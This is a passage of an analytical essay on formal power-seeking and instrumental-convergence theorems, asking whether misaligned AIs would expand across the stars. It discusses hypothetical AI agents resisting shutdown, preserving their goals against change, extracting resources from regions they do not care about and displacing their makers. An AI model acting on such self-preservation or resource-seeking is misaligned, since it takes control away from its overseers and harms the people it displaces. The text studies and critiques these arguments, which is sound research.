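One of the theorems avoids this difficulty because it concerns where a patient agent ends up rather than what it does next. If there are far more arrangements to settle into among the stars than at home, most reward functions rank one of those distant arrangements highest, and the AI must eventually leave to reach it. This theorem applies only to agents that care solely about the long-run average reward, so a delay of a million years makes no difference to them. The theorems that hold for every value of γ require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller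 one with the same timing. That condition isn't met here, because rewards among the stars come later than rewards at home.

For an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year, a reward 2,000 years away is worth about two billionths as much as the same reward today. Such an AI might go to the nearest stars, but it would have almost no reason to care about the far side of the Galaxy. The theorems compare reward functions at a given discount rate, so we can't use them to work out what fraction of AIs would be patient enough to expand that far.

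Extrapolating from their theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They divide the universe into regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources it uses in a region may produce new ones, which it can use anywhere at the next step, and it can save whatever it doesn't use. The agent has a separate utility function for each region, and its total utility is the undiscounted sum over all regions and all steps up to some final one.

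They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources that the agent puts in and sometimes yields more. The philosopher David Thorstad restates their three theorems about such plans in a critical paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024):

- If the agent is indifferent to a region and can fit a cheap lunch there into an optimal strategy, the strategy remains optimal when it does so.
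- If the extra resources would let it gain utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, but only up to some limit c, every optimal strategy still extracts resources from it when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

If an agent is indifferent to a region, nothing that happens there can affect its utility, so the region matters to it only for what it can carry away. This is true even if the agent has no hostility toward anyone who lives there.

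Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which every region has m bits, each set to 1, 0 or X. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 1, which turns it into a disordered X, and spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It gives each region a weight and wants as many 1s as possible, counted by weight. If its home region has a weight of 1 and a distant region has a weight of 0.2, each 1 it burns in the distant region loses it 0.2 per step there and lets it gain 1 per step at home. So it burns every 1 in the distant region for as long as there are 0s at home to turn into 1s. The agent also changes regions it cares about a lot, by filling them with 1s.

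This partly answers the worry about independent draws, because an AI whose goal concerns a single place may still have a use for everywhere else. However, the answer depends on several assumptions.

To keep expanding, an agent must have a use for more resources. In the toy universe, an agent that cares only about its home region is completely satisfied once all m bits there are 1, which takes at most m units of energy from outside. It can get all of that energy from one distant region full of 1s, and then it has no reason to touch the other regions, even if there are a million of them. The theorems show that this agent will leave home, but not that it will spread through the universe.

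Resources must also be worth moving. Energy in the toy universe passes between regions for free. In the real one, accelerating hydrogen to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 0.5% of the energy equivalent of its mass, while fusing it into helium releases about 0.7%. An AI that shipped hydrogen home as fuel at that speed would spend some 70% of the yield on transport, even before it had slowed the cargo down. At a hundredth of the speed of light the cost falls below 1% of the yield, and the journey from a star four light-years away takes 400 years. So for a patient AI the lunch really is cheap. (An AI that wants to build things everywhere can use the matter where it finds it and avoid most of this cost.)

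The model also leaves out risk. In Thorstad's restatement, the state of a region and the agent's action there determine what happens next, so probes never fail or turn against their maker. Without uncertainty, the agent has no reason to expand as insurance against losses. The theorems therefore support expansion to gain more resources, as the narrow rule requires, but don't cover an AI that expands only to protect what it has.

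Finally, the agent in the toy universe always prefers 1s to 0s in a region it cares about. The general model also allows for an agent that likes a region best in its natural state. Such an agent leaves the region alone unless it can gain more by using the region's resources elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what follows from each set of weights, but not how common each set is. If we count equally by drawing the weights independently from a continuous distribution, practically no agent gives any region a weight of exactly zero. Almost every agent then has some use for almost every region, so s is again close to 1. Agents that care about only one region are common only under a measure that assigns them a substantial probability.

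### Useful means and actual pursuit

Thorstad restates these results to argue that they don't support the fears people base on them. He develops the argument further in a revised paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In both papers he separates three claims. The weakest is that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those means. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

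He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Although most people want some money and power, hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most of us find the idea unappealing.

To support the visibility objection, the strongest claim would have to be that most misaligned AIs would pursue resources as far as other stars. Part of Thorstad's argument loses its force here, because a barren star, unlike a bank, has no customers or owners, and an AI with ordinary scruples could take it without harming anyone. His point about degree still applies in full, since an AI could value resources and acquire plenty of them around its own star without wanting a galaxy.

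Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests a reply in defense of counting every goal equally. He grants that an agent might have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, and so might refuse to seek it even when power would be useful. But if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities roughly balance, and agents may still choose power more often than not.

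The same reply can be made about expansion, but it would lower s. If attitudes to expansion itself were strong enough to outweigh everything else, about half of the AIs would stay at home, and s would be 50% instead of nearly 100%. This difference would matter if there have been only three misaligned AIs, but hardly at all if there have been a thousand, because even a share of 1% would then make silence very improbable.

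Another of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems about options mostly concern shutdown. An agent that plans to disempower humanity will resist being switched off, but this doesn't show that agents are likely to have such plans in the first place. Turner and colleagues' notion of power is also compatible with any goal at all, and an agent might seek it in order to save the whales. (The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, likewise finds a tendency to keep options open but doubts that it leads to taking power from humans.)

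Thorstad then argues that the same counting can also favour a harmless outcome. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then we could make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means no longer counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

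An AI that stays home with a large computer has its own Dreamland, since it can simulate a vast number of different worlds. If every simulated world counts as a separate outcome, the count still favours expansion, because a computer made from a thousand stars could run all the same simulations and many more. But if the AI sees little difference between the simulated worlds, the extra ones add almost nothing to what it can get at home.

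Thorstad's most general complaint is that permutations of an agent's values have no influence on what the agent does. An agent acts on the values it has, and it matters that most permutations would lead it to act differently only if it could easily have had one of them. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady cross the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, he would prefer a crime under most permutations of his values, but he is no more likely to commit one.

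This point is convincing for agents whose values we know something about. A defender of equal counting can answer that the count describes our ignorance, not the agent's psychology. Turner and colleagues limit their claim in much the same way. They write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power under the conditions of their theorems, but that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

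When an AI is misaligned, we know that its designers did not fully succeed, but we still know a good deal about its goals. Thorstad's example of slight misalignment is a system that values people drinking green tea a little too much. If it is powerful enough to displace its makers, it counts as a misaligned AI, yet its goals are nothing like a random permutation of theirs.

He also doubts that the problem would last, because designers could give an AI a bounded utility function, make it averse to risk or have it give a high weight to the region where humans live. These are reasonable suggestions for people building an AI, but they explain the empty sky much less well. Nearly every civilisation that lost control of its AI would have to have taken such a precaution, and the precaution would have to have worked even though the AI was misaligned in other ways.

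### When power doesn't settle the choice

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and he tries to state that truth without assuming a particular environment. His agent maximises expected utility over a finite set of outcomes. He draws its utility function from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function in advance, provided that the agent is practically never indifferent between all outcomes. He measures the power of a position by the lotteries it makes available. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, such as a 50% chance of one and a 50% chance of another.

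If one position offers every lottery that a second offers, and others too, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also lets the agent improve on each of the second's lotteries in every direction, whatever the agent wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get there. Tarsney argues that survival and free information fit this description fairly well. He finds the link to all-purpose resources "a bit more tenuous", because supposing that they help with every end requires a good deal of idealisation.

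In real choices, an agent usually gains some possibilities and loses others, and then power may not determine which option most goals favor. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely.

An agent that thinks one outcome is worthless and the other nine are perfect will want to rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. If it thinks one outcome is perfect and the other nine are worthless, it will want to promote the good one, for an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses cases like these to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents are likely to choose, because their choices also depend on whether they are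 easy or hard to please.

Expansion may well be a choice of this kind. It lets an AI reach outcomes it could never reach from home, but it may also make some bad outcomes more likely, for instance if copies of the AI drift from its goal and return as rivals.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting. An AI that has displaced its makers and has no rivals is closer to this position than an AI in a world with many competing powers. But he adds that an agent might not seek such power if its prospects were already very good or seeking it had serious downsides, and he leaves calculating how often this would happen to future work.

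Suppose that an AI can bring about 1,000 different outcomes at home and an enormous number in space, and that expanding carries a 1% risk of ending in a worthless outcome with a utility of 0. We draw each outcome's utility independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The best outcome in space then has a utility very close to 1, so expanding has an expected utility of about 0.99. The AI does better by expanding only if all 1,000 outcomes at home are worth less than that, and the chance of this is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Nearly all of these AIs would expand if there were no risk, but a 1% risk is enough to keep nearly all of them at home, because the best outcome there is already almost as good as the best one in space.

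Suppose instead that each AI gives a utility of 1 to one outcome in a million, chosen at random, and 0 to all the rest. Only about one AI in a thousand can get an outcome it wants by staying home. The others have nothing to lose by leaving, so s is about 99.9% despite the risk. The two calculations differ only in which utility functions they include, since both count every included function equally and treat all outcomes alike.

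## Why equal counting depends on how goals are described

Equal counting also depends on a utility function's domain, which is the set of things it assigns numbers to. One function might score everything an AI sees, another the final state of the world, and another the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions. For the same agent in the same environment, the share of utility functions that favour survival can be nearly all on one domain and exactly half on another.

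### Five moves on a four-pixel screen

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, showed this with an agent that watches a black-and-white screen and acts by flipping its pixels. In a small version, the screen has four pixels, all black at the start, and the agent makes five moves. It begins by flipping either pixel 1 or pixel 2. If it flips pixel 1, it loses all influence, and the screen stays the same whatever the agent does next. If it flips pixel 2, it keeps control, and on each of the four remaining moves it can flip any one pixel or leave the screen alone. (The option of leaving the screen alone is an addition to Turner's example. The calculations in this section are original unless they come from a named source.)

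Suppose the utility function depends on everything the agent sees, from the first move to the last. After flipping pixel 1, the agent sees the same picture five times, so there is only one possible history. After flipping pixel 2, it has five options on each of four moves, which makes 5^4 = 625 different histories. Flipping pixel 1 is best only if the one history that follows it has the highest utility of all 626.

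If we take all the permutations of a utility function without ties, each history gets the highest number equally often. So 625 out of every 626 permutations, or about 99.8%, favour pixel 2. Turner gets results of this kind with swaps like those in the two-room example, but here we can swap the frozen history's number with that of any of 625 others.

The imbalance grows very fast with the size of the screen and the number of moves. With 10,000 pixels and 50 moves, an agent that keeps control and flips a pixel every time can choose among 10,000^49, or 10^196, histories. Even a partial loss of control creates a large imbalance. If flipping pixel 1 on the small screen left the agent with two options per move instead of none, it would have 16 histories after pixel 1 and 625 after pixel 2, and 97.5% of permutations would still favour pixel 2.

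Now suppose that only the final state matters, as it does for an agent that will stay in that state forever and cares about its long-run average reward. A state consists of the picture on the screen and whether the agent still has control. Four pixels can form only 16 pictures, so the 625 histories end in 16 states, and the frozen screen adds one more. So 16 of every 17 permutations, or about 94%, favour pixel 2. Extra moves do not raise this figure. If the agent had 50 moves left after the first, it could choose among some 10^35 histories, but they would still end in the same 16 pictures.

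(Turner gives the same count of 16, but his agent has to flip a pixel on every move. The number of white pixels then alternates between odd and even, so the agent can end on only eight of the pictures, and the share would be eight in nine.)

Even the definition of a state matters. If the utility function depended only on the picture and not on whether the agent still had control, flipping pixel 1 could never be better than flipping pixel 2, because an agent in control can produce the frozen picture too. The two moves would be equally good in one permutation out of 16, and flipping pixel 2 would be better in the rest.

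Finally, suppose the utility function covers the agent's actions as well as what it sees. An agent that has lost control can still press the buttons, although nothing on the screen changes. Each of its 625 possible sequences of presses can now have its own utility, and an agent that keeps control has exactly as many options. Swapping the utilities of the two sets turns every function for which pixel 1 is best into one for which pixel 2 is best, and vice versa. So each move is best for exactly half of the permutations.

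| What the utility function covers | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Share favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | 625 | 99.8% |
| The final state | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| Actions and what the agent sees | 625 | 625 | 50% |

Turner compares the behaviour of agents with random goals of this last kind to random twitching. He concludes that agents converge on survival because they care about results, whether observations or states of the world, and not simply because they maximise utility.

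A commenter on his example recalled an experiment with chess programs that fits this conclusion. The programmers gave every position a random score. A program that looked only one move ahead played at random. But programs that searched more deeply beat those that searched less deeply, because they tended to choose moves that gave their pieces more freedom. Such moves lead to more positions, and the best random score is more likely to be among them.

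### From the screen to the stars

The expansion share s differs greatly across the three domains. If the utility function covers final states, s is practically 1, because nearly all possible final states require the AI to leave home. This is the earlier result for an AI that can put each star into one of ten conditions.

If the function covers what the AI sees, the AI has strong reason to survive but may have little reason to travel to other stars. An AI that controls its own camera can put a screen in front of it and show itself any sequence of images, so travelling adds no new sequences. Such an AI might still expand to protect the camera and the screen, so it can count as expansionist under the broad rule, but s is close to zero under the narrow rule.

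If the function covers actions, s is close to zero under both rules. The AI's favourite sequence of actions is equally likely to be any sequence, so the AI expands only if a random sequence builds and launches a working probe. Suppose each action is chosen from ten options and a launch takes 1,000 correct actions in a row. Even if 10^500 such sequences led to a launch, and the AI performed 10^20 actions, the expected number of launches would be 10^−480.

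There is good reason to exclude such AIs, because misaligned AI can be the Great Filter only if it displaces its makers, and an AI that twitches at random would not. But excluding them relies on knowing something about which goals lead to which behaviour. Once we use that knowledge to discard most of the functions on a domain, we are no longer counting them all equally.

### A log that nobody reads

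One critic of the power-seeking theorems bases an objection on the problem of domains. If we add a log to the environment that records every action the agent takes and has no other effect, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, because their logs would differ. Equal counting over states then becomes equal counting over actions, and the tendency to survive disappears, even though the environment otherwise works as it did before. In one version of the objection, a student describes everything she does in a blog that no one reads, and it would be very odd if the blog took away her reasons for staying alive.

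In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that we can't freely choose how to describe the states of a Markov decision process (MDP), the kind of model the theorems use. The agent's design determines what it receives as input and what it can do, which, along with how the environment works, determines the set of states.

He uses Pac-Man as an example. If the agent represented the game-over screen after the red ghost catches the player as five googolplex different states, and reward functions could tell these states apart, most reward functions would favour dying immediately, because dying would lead to so many possible end states. We can check how the agent represents the game, and it does not represent the screen this way.

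A commenter replied that the subjective choice now lay in selecting the inputs and outputs. Turner disagreed, because the inputs and outputs of the agents that people build are a matter of fact. He said predictions should combine knowledge of the environment with beliefs about how designers will build the agent and which reward functions an agent of that design will have.

This works well for an agent whose design we can inspect. But the visibility objection is about AIs that unknown civilisations may have built, and nobody knows how those AIs represent the world. Even knowing their inputs might not tell us which differences to count, since an AI can record a difference that has no bearing on its goal. Its camera may record the position of every leaf on a tree when its goal concerns only whether the tree is alive. To say what a typical misaligned AI would do, we would need to weight the possible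 ways of representing the world as well as the goals.

The critic also argued that the physical world may already contain a log of the agent's actions. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the exact present state of the world determines its whole past, including everything the agent has done. Turner agrees that an agent able to observe such a world completely is in much the same position as one whose goals cover its actions, but he adds that reversible laws are not enough if the agent sees only part of the world. So the share of expansionist AIs depends on how finely we describe the stars. Nearly every AI leaves home if we distinguish ten conditions per star, but practically none does if we specify the exact position and motion of every particle, because each sequence of actions then leads to its own final state.

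Turner's other reply is that real goals have structure. Suppose we draw random goals for the original environment and then add the log. None of those goals depends on the log, so the agents behave as before. The tendency to survive disappears only if we draw new goals that may depend on every entry in the log, and goals that people might give an agent are rarely like that. He therefore expects agents to converge on survival in practice, even though most functions on the larger domain would not lead them to it.

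The critic wanted something similar, which was to weight each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it, with more weight for functions that have short descriptions. Both sides thus rely on a judgement about which goals are realistic. That is a sensible way to proceed, but the judgement has to come from somewhere other than the count. (Turner later added a warning to his pixel example. He still thinks its technical claims are correct but considers it practically irrelevant to making AI safe, because trained systems do not follow optimal policies and their reward functions are not their goals.)

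### Random desires about whole worlds

Some philosophers have nevertheless examined what happens when goals have no structure at all. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Her desires give a number to each "world", a complete way things might turn out for all she knows. Gallow mostly lets these worlds include which act Sia chooses, since a real agent can care about what it does as well as what results. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, might dislike taking time off to gather resources. Including the act in the world has much the same effect as adding a log.

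He spreads probability over Sia's desires in a way that satisfies three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same average degree.
- Her desires are as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- How much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Any set of desires can be reflected around the average, so that a world she values at 3 points above it moves to 3 points below. The reflected desires are just as probable as the original ones, and they reverse her preference between the two acts. If her only options were to launch probes or to stay at home for good, there would be a 50% chance that she would launch them.

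With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be chosen. Gallow calls this a bias, and told a commenter that he means only that the probability of the choice is above 1/N when there are N options. He compares it to people's liking for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

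He finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. To show this, he also assumes that Sia's desires about each world follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to. If it leads to one world for certain, we are as uncertain about its expected utility as we are about how much Sia likes that world. If it could lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds, her likes and dislikes mostly cancel out, and our uncertainty is only a tenth as large. An act whose expected utility is more uncertain is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

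The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time, and the others 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that when there are n acts, the chance that Sia chooses any given one is at least 1/2^(n − 1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act that leaves nearly everything to chance has an expected utility close to the average, so it is the best of three if both other acts fall below the average, which has a probability of one-half times one-half.

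Sia's second bias is towards keeping her present desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first prize. Changing her desires leads to one particular world, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two others. When all three worlds have the same distribution of utilities, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

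*Instrumental Divergence* treats this as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of what nearly any agent would pursue. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues separately that means-end rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because giving up a goal is not a failure to take a means to any goal the agent has. Sia avoids this difficulty only if she judges a change in her desires by the desires she has before it, as Gallow's calculation assumes.

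The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose a different prize is offered each day, and Sia can take it or wait for the next, but the game ends once she takes one. If there are ten prizes whose utilities have the same distribution, the first is her favourite a tenth of the time, so she waits on the first day with 90% probability. This agrees with the earlier calculation about an AI that can switch itself off or stay on.

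### Why there is no bias towards resources

Gallow argues that the third bias, towards having more choices later, is not a bias towards being safer, richer or more powerful, even though an agent with more resources can do more. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, the bias makes her much more likely to play.

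He also sees no general reason why acquiring resources or technology would leave less to chance. Developing new technology or improving one's own mind often has unpredictable results, so the first bias may even count against doing either. Nor can we assume that a superintelligence would acquire resources at little sacrifice. That depends on how much it would mind what acquiring them takes, and we have supposed that we know nothing about what Sia wants.

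Gallow therefore finds no bias towards acquiring resources, though he does not rule one out in particular decisions. He assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions. He concludes that the biases he finds give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligence would by default cause an existential catastrophe.

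Expansion into space probably offers more later choices and also leaves more to chance, so one bias favors it and the other counts against it. When a commenter described a decision of this kind, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Even when far more plans involve expanding than staying at home, s, the probability that the AI expands, can be high or low. Suppose that an AI has ten plans for staying at home and 1,000 for expanding. If every plan has a certain result, s is 1,000/1,010, or 99%. But suppose instead that each plan for expanding could lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds, while the plans for staying at home remain certain. If desires are normally distributed, the best plan for expanding is typically only about a third of a single world's standard deviation above the average. The AI expands only if all ten plans for staying at home are worse than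 that, which happens about 1% of the time, so s falls to about 1%.

This result depends on giving equal weight to every way of caring about worlds. Gallow has good reason to allow for an AI that dislikes some act for its own sake, but that doesn't show such dislikes are as common or as strong as any other desire. One commenter expected the assumption that desires are independent to fail badly in practice, because an agent should value similar worlds similarly. The commenter thought it more important that the paper does not seem to question the idea of a randomly selected goal.

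### Long sequences of choices

Jeremy Gillen, another commenter, told Gallow that the models left out the point of instrumental convergence, which is getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later. He expected most agents with random goals to gain power early and use it afterwards. Gallow answered that his results extend to sequences of choices. An agent that commits to a complete plan at the start, given any two complete plans, is equally likely to prefer either one.

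Gillen accepted the result about pairs of plans but argued that it doesn't establish how the best plans usually begin. In his example, a long list of numbers describes the world. One plan makes a million small changes to the numbers, and another first improves the agent's technology, then makes 999,999 larger changes. The agent may be equally likely to prefer either of these two particular plans, but nearly all the best plans could still begin with the improvement. Gillen made the environment predictable and kept the number of available actions constant so that neither of Gallow's competing biases would apply.

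The logical point is correct. In the game with ten prizes, Sia is equally likely to prefer the first prize or the second, yet she nearly always waits. But whether the improvement is favoured depends on the domain and on how the goals treat similar results.

Suppose a world consists of a single number, which starts at 0, and an agent has ten moves. It can add or subtract 1 on every move, or it can use the first move to improve its technology and then add or subtract 100 on each of the other nine. Without the improvement, the number can end at 11 different values between −10 and 10. With it, the number can end much further from 0, between −900 and 900, but at only ten different values. If the agent's utilities for all these values are independent of each other, the improvement is the best choice in ten cases out of 21, or about 48%.

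Now suppose the agent wants the number to end as close as possible to some target, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. The improvement is better whenever the target is more than 55 away from 0, which is true about 94% of the time. It is usually better for these goals because nearby results satisfy them almost equally well. Gillen noted that his example depends a little on how one sets up the distribution over desires, but this small version depends almost entirely on it.

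Gallow had invited this kind of objection. He said that his assumptions about rationality were just standard expected utility theory, and that critics should instead question how he spread probability over Sia's desires. But he wanted them to propose another distribution. Gillen's example suggests one in which similar results have similar value, as they do for many of the goals people imagine for an AI. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value a million nearly as much as a million and one.

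### Infinitely many goals

All these examples have a finite number of outcomes. If there are infinitely many possible goals, equal counting has a more serious problem, because no probability distribution can treat them all equally.

Suppose that we could number the goals 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and that each had the same probability. If this probability were above zero, however small, enough goals would add up to more than 100%. If it were exactly zero, they would all add up to zero. Neither is possible, since the total has to be exactly 100%. (Some theorists drop the rule that infinitely many separate probabilities must add up in this way. That permits distributions in which each goal has a probability of zero, but there are many such distributions, and they disagree about the shares of large groups of goals.)

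We can't avoid the problem by counting the first thousand goals, then the first million, and seeing where the share settles, because the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose some AIs want to pile up exactly n stones on their home planet, and others want to place beacons at exactly n other stars, where n can be any whole number from 1 upwards. If we list the two kinds of goal alternately, the share that require leaving home settles at half. If we list 99 beacon goals after each stone goal, it settles at 99%, even though both lists contain every goal exactly once.

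An unbounded utility scale creates the same difficulty, because no probability distribution can give equal probability to the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on forever. Gallow's normal distribution isn't uniform either, because it makes utilities near the average more likely than those far from it. A uniform distribution is possible if we keep all utilities between 0 and 1, but this is also a choice. A distribution that is uniform over one quantity may not be uniform over another, as the example of limits measured in light-years showed.

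The shape of the distribution of utilities can change how many AIs expand, even if we treat all outcomes alike. Suppose that staying at home has one certain outcome, while expansion has so many equally likely outcomes that its expected utility is practically the average. If utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, as Gallow assumes, half of the AIs expand. Suppose instead that utilities follow an exponential distribution, in which most outcomes are mediocre and a few are superb. The outcome at home is then worse than average for 63% of the AIs, so they expand. If we reverse that distribution, so that most outcomes are good and a few are terrible, 37% expand.

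Turner suggests that finite sets may be enough in practice, because a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes. That makes equal counting possible again, but the result depends on which outcomes the mind distinguishes. If an AI distinguishes 1,000 outcomes at home and lumps everything it could do elsewhere into one, the chance that its favourite outcome requires leaving is 1 in 1,001. If the grouping is reversed, the chance is 1,000 in 1,001.

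## The case from weighting goals by simplicity

No probability distribution can give infinitely many goals equal weight, so some goals must weigh more than others. Simplicity weighting gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Turner has suggested that it might restore the tendency to seek power in cases where that tendency disappears when goals are counted equally.

### Description length

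Kolmogorov complexity measures how long a description has to be. The complexity K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program must contain the whole record.

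The same idea applies to utility functions. A utility function is computable if a program can take a description of any outcome and work out its utility. The function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that does this. For an AI that wants paperclips, the program has to recognise paperclips and count them. If we draw the utility of each outcome independently, there is no rule to follow, so the program needs a table with an entry for every outcome.

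Simplicity weighting gives a utility function u the weight 2^(−K(u)), so each extra bit in the shortest program for u halves its weight. The formula comes from the idea of writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance that the first k tosses produce a particular k-bit program is 2^(−k). In a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another, these chances add up to at most 1, even with infinitely many programs. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights therefore gives a probability distribution over infinitely many goals.

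Carlsmith notes in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that any distribution over an infinite list of programs must favour shorter ones in some sense, because only finitely many programs can have a probability above any given threshold. The formula 2^(−K) also fixes how fast the weights fall.

Ray Solomonoff introduced weights like these in the 1960s as a way of making predictions. He considered every program that could have produced the data so far and gave the shorter ones more say about what comes next. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later used the same weights to define the intelligence of an agent π, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

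Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in each. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes the weights as Solomonoff's distribution, extended to environments that respond to what the agent does. Each environment includes the rule for handing out rewards, so weighting environments also weights tasks. But Legg and Hutter were deciding how much each task should count in a test, not predicting which goals an AI would have.

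### Why short goals might favour expansion

The best argument for a high expansion share under this measure is that the goals that spoil convergence have long descriptions. Suppose an AI wants to perform one arbitrary sequence of 1,000 actions, each chosen from ten options. Specifying that sequence takes about 3,300 bits, so the goal has practically no weight. (Calculations in this section are original unless attributed to a source.) The action log seems to lose its importance too, because a utility function that treats every entry differently is very long.

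Adding limits to a goal also lengthens its description, which lowers its weight. "As much hydrogen as possible" has no limit on place, time or amount, so it is shorter than the same goal with "within ten light years", "for the next century" or "up to a million tonnes" added. An AI with the shortest version has a use for every star it can reach, so it is expansionist even under the narrow rule.

Carlsmith accepts part of this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which also contains his discussion of simplicity. He writes that one basic reason to expect long-term goals is that goals have no time limits by default, and that making an AI indifferent to what happens after some date takes extra work. An AI given five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care whether anyone solves it after the time is up. He is less persuaded that goals are very resource-hungry by default, which he finds "quite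 un-obvious".

Turner proposed the general idea in an online exchange with a sceptic about convergence. He agreed that convergence might not follow if we draw utility functions uniformly over entire histories of the universe. But he said that under a simplicity prior over computable utility functions, the power-seeking ones "might have most of ...".

That is a conjecture, and Turner has proved something much weaker. In the example with two rooms, the room on the right offers more possibilities. We can turn any program for a reward function that favours left into one that favours right by adding an instruction to swap the matching states of the two rooms before looking up their rewards. If the instruction takes c bits, each function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, with at least 2^(−c) times as much weight. So the functions that favour right have, in total, at least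 2^(−c) times the weight of those that favour left.

If c is 15, this guarantees the right-hand room only 1/33,000 of the left-hand room's weight. Turner at first claimed c was the same for every environment, but later corrected this. The instruction has to contain enough information about the environment to find the matching states, so it gets longer as the environment gets more complex. The critic who raised the problem of the action log thought the instruction would take well over 100 bits even for a very simple environment, which would reduce the guarantee to less than one part in 10^30.

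Turner considers the bound extremely loose, because it counts only the power-seeking functions produced by rearranging other functions in one particular way. There are many other rearrangements, and he finds it implausible that all of them are complex. He cannot prove that power-seeking functions have at least as much weight as the rest, because the functions that don't favour power might be especially short in some programming languages. A proof of his conjecture would therefore have to specify a particular language or a restricted class of languages.

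The number of goals that favour expansion matters much less under simplicity weighting than under equal counting. Suppose that for each goal that keeps an AI at home, there are a million rearranged versions that would make it leave. Equal counting then favours leaving by a million to one. But a program for one of those versions has to specify which one, and this takes about 20 extra bits if none of them is special. Each version therefore has about a millionth of the original's weight, and all of them together have no more weight than the original. One researcher had argued that the power-seeking results would look much the same under a simplicity prior, but withdrew the claim after the critic pointed out that the rearrangements take extra bits to describe.

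Turner took a different view of utility functions that cover actions. He wrote that short programs can reward any particular action at any particular time, so a simplicity prior would change the numbers for these functions but not the conclusion that they produce no convergence. The critic replied that such functions with short descriptions are a tiny fraction of all functions that depend on the history of actions. That is true, but the relevant comparison is with short goals of other kinds, and nobody in the exchange worked out which kind would get more weight.

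### A toy example

To see how sensitive the result is, suppose there are only four possible goals, with invented description lengths. Wanting as much of something as possible takes 20 bits to describe, wanting it only up to a certain amount takes 26, and wanting it only in a certain place takes 30. Wanting to stop at once is very simple, so we give it 18 bits.

| Goal | Length in bits | Relative weight | Share of AIs | Share if "stop at once" takes 22 bits |
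|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 20 | 1,024 | 19.9% | 79.0% |
| Limited in amount | 26 | 16 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Limited in place | 30 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Stop at once | 18 | 4,096 | 79.7% | 19.7% |

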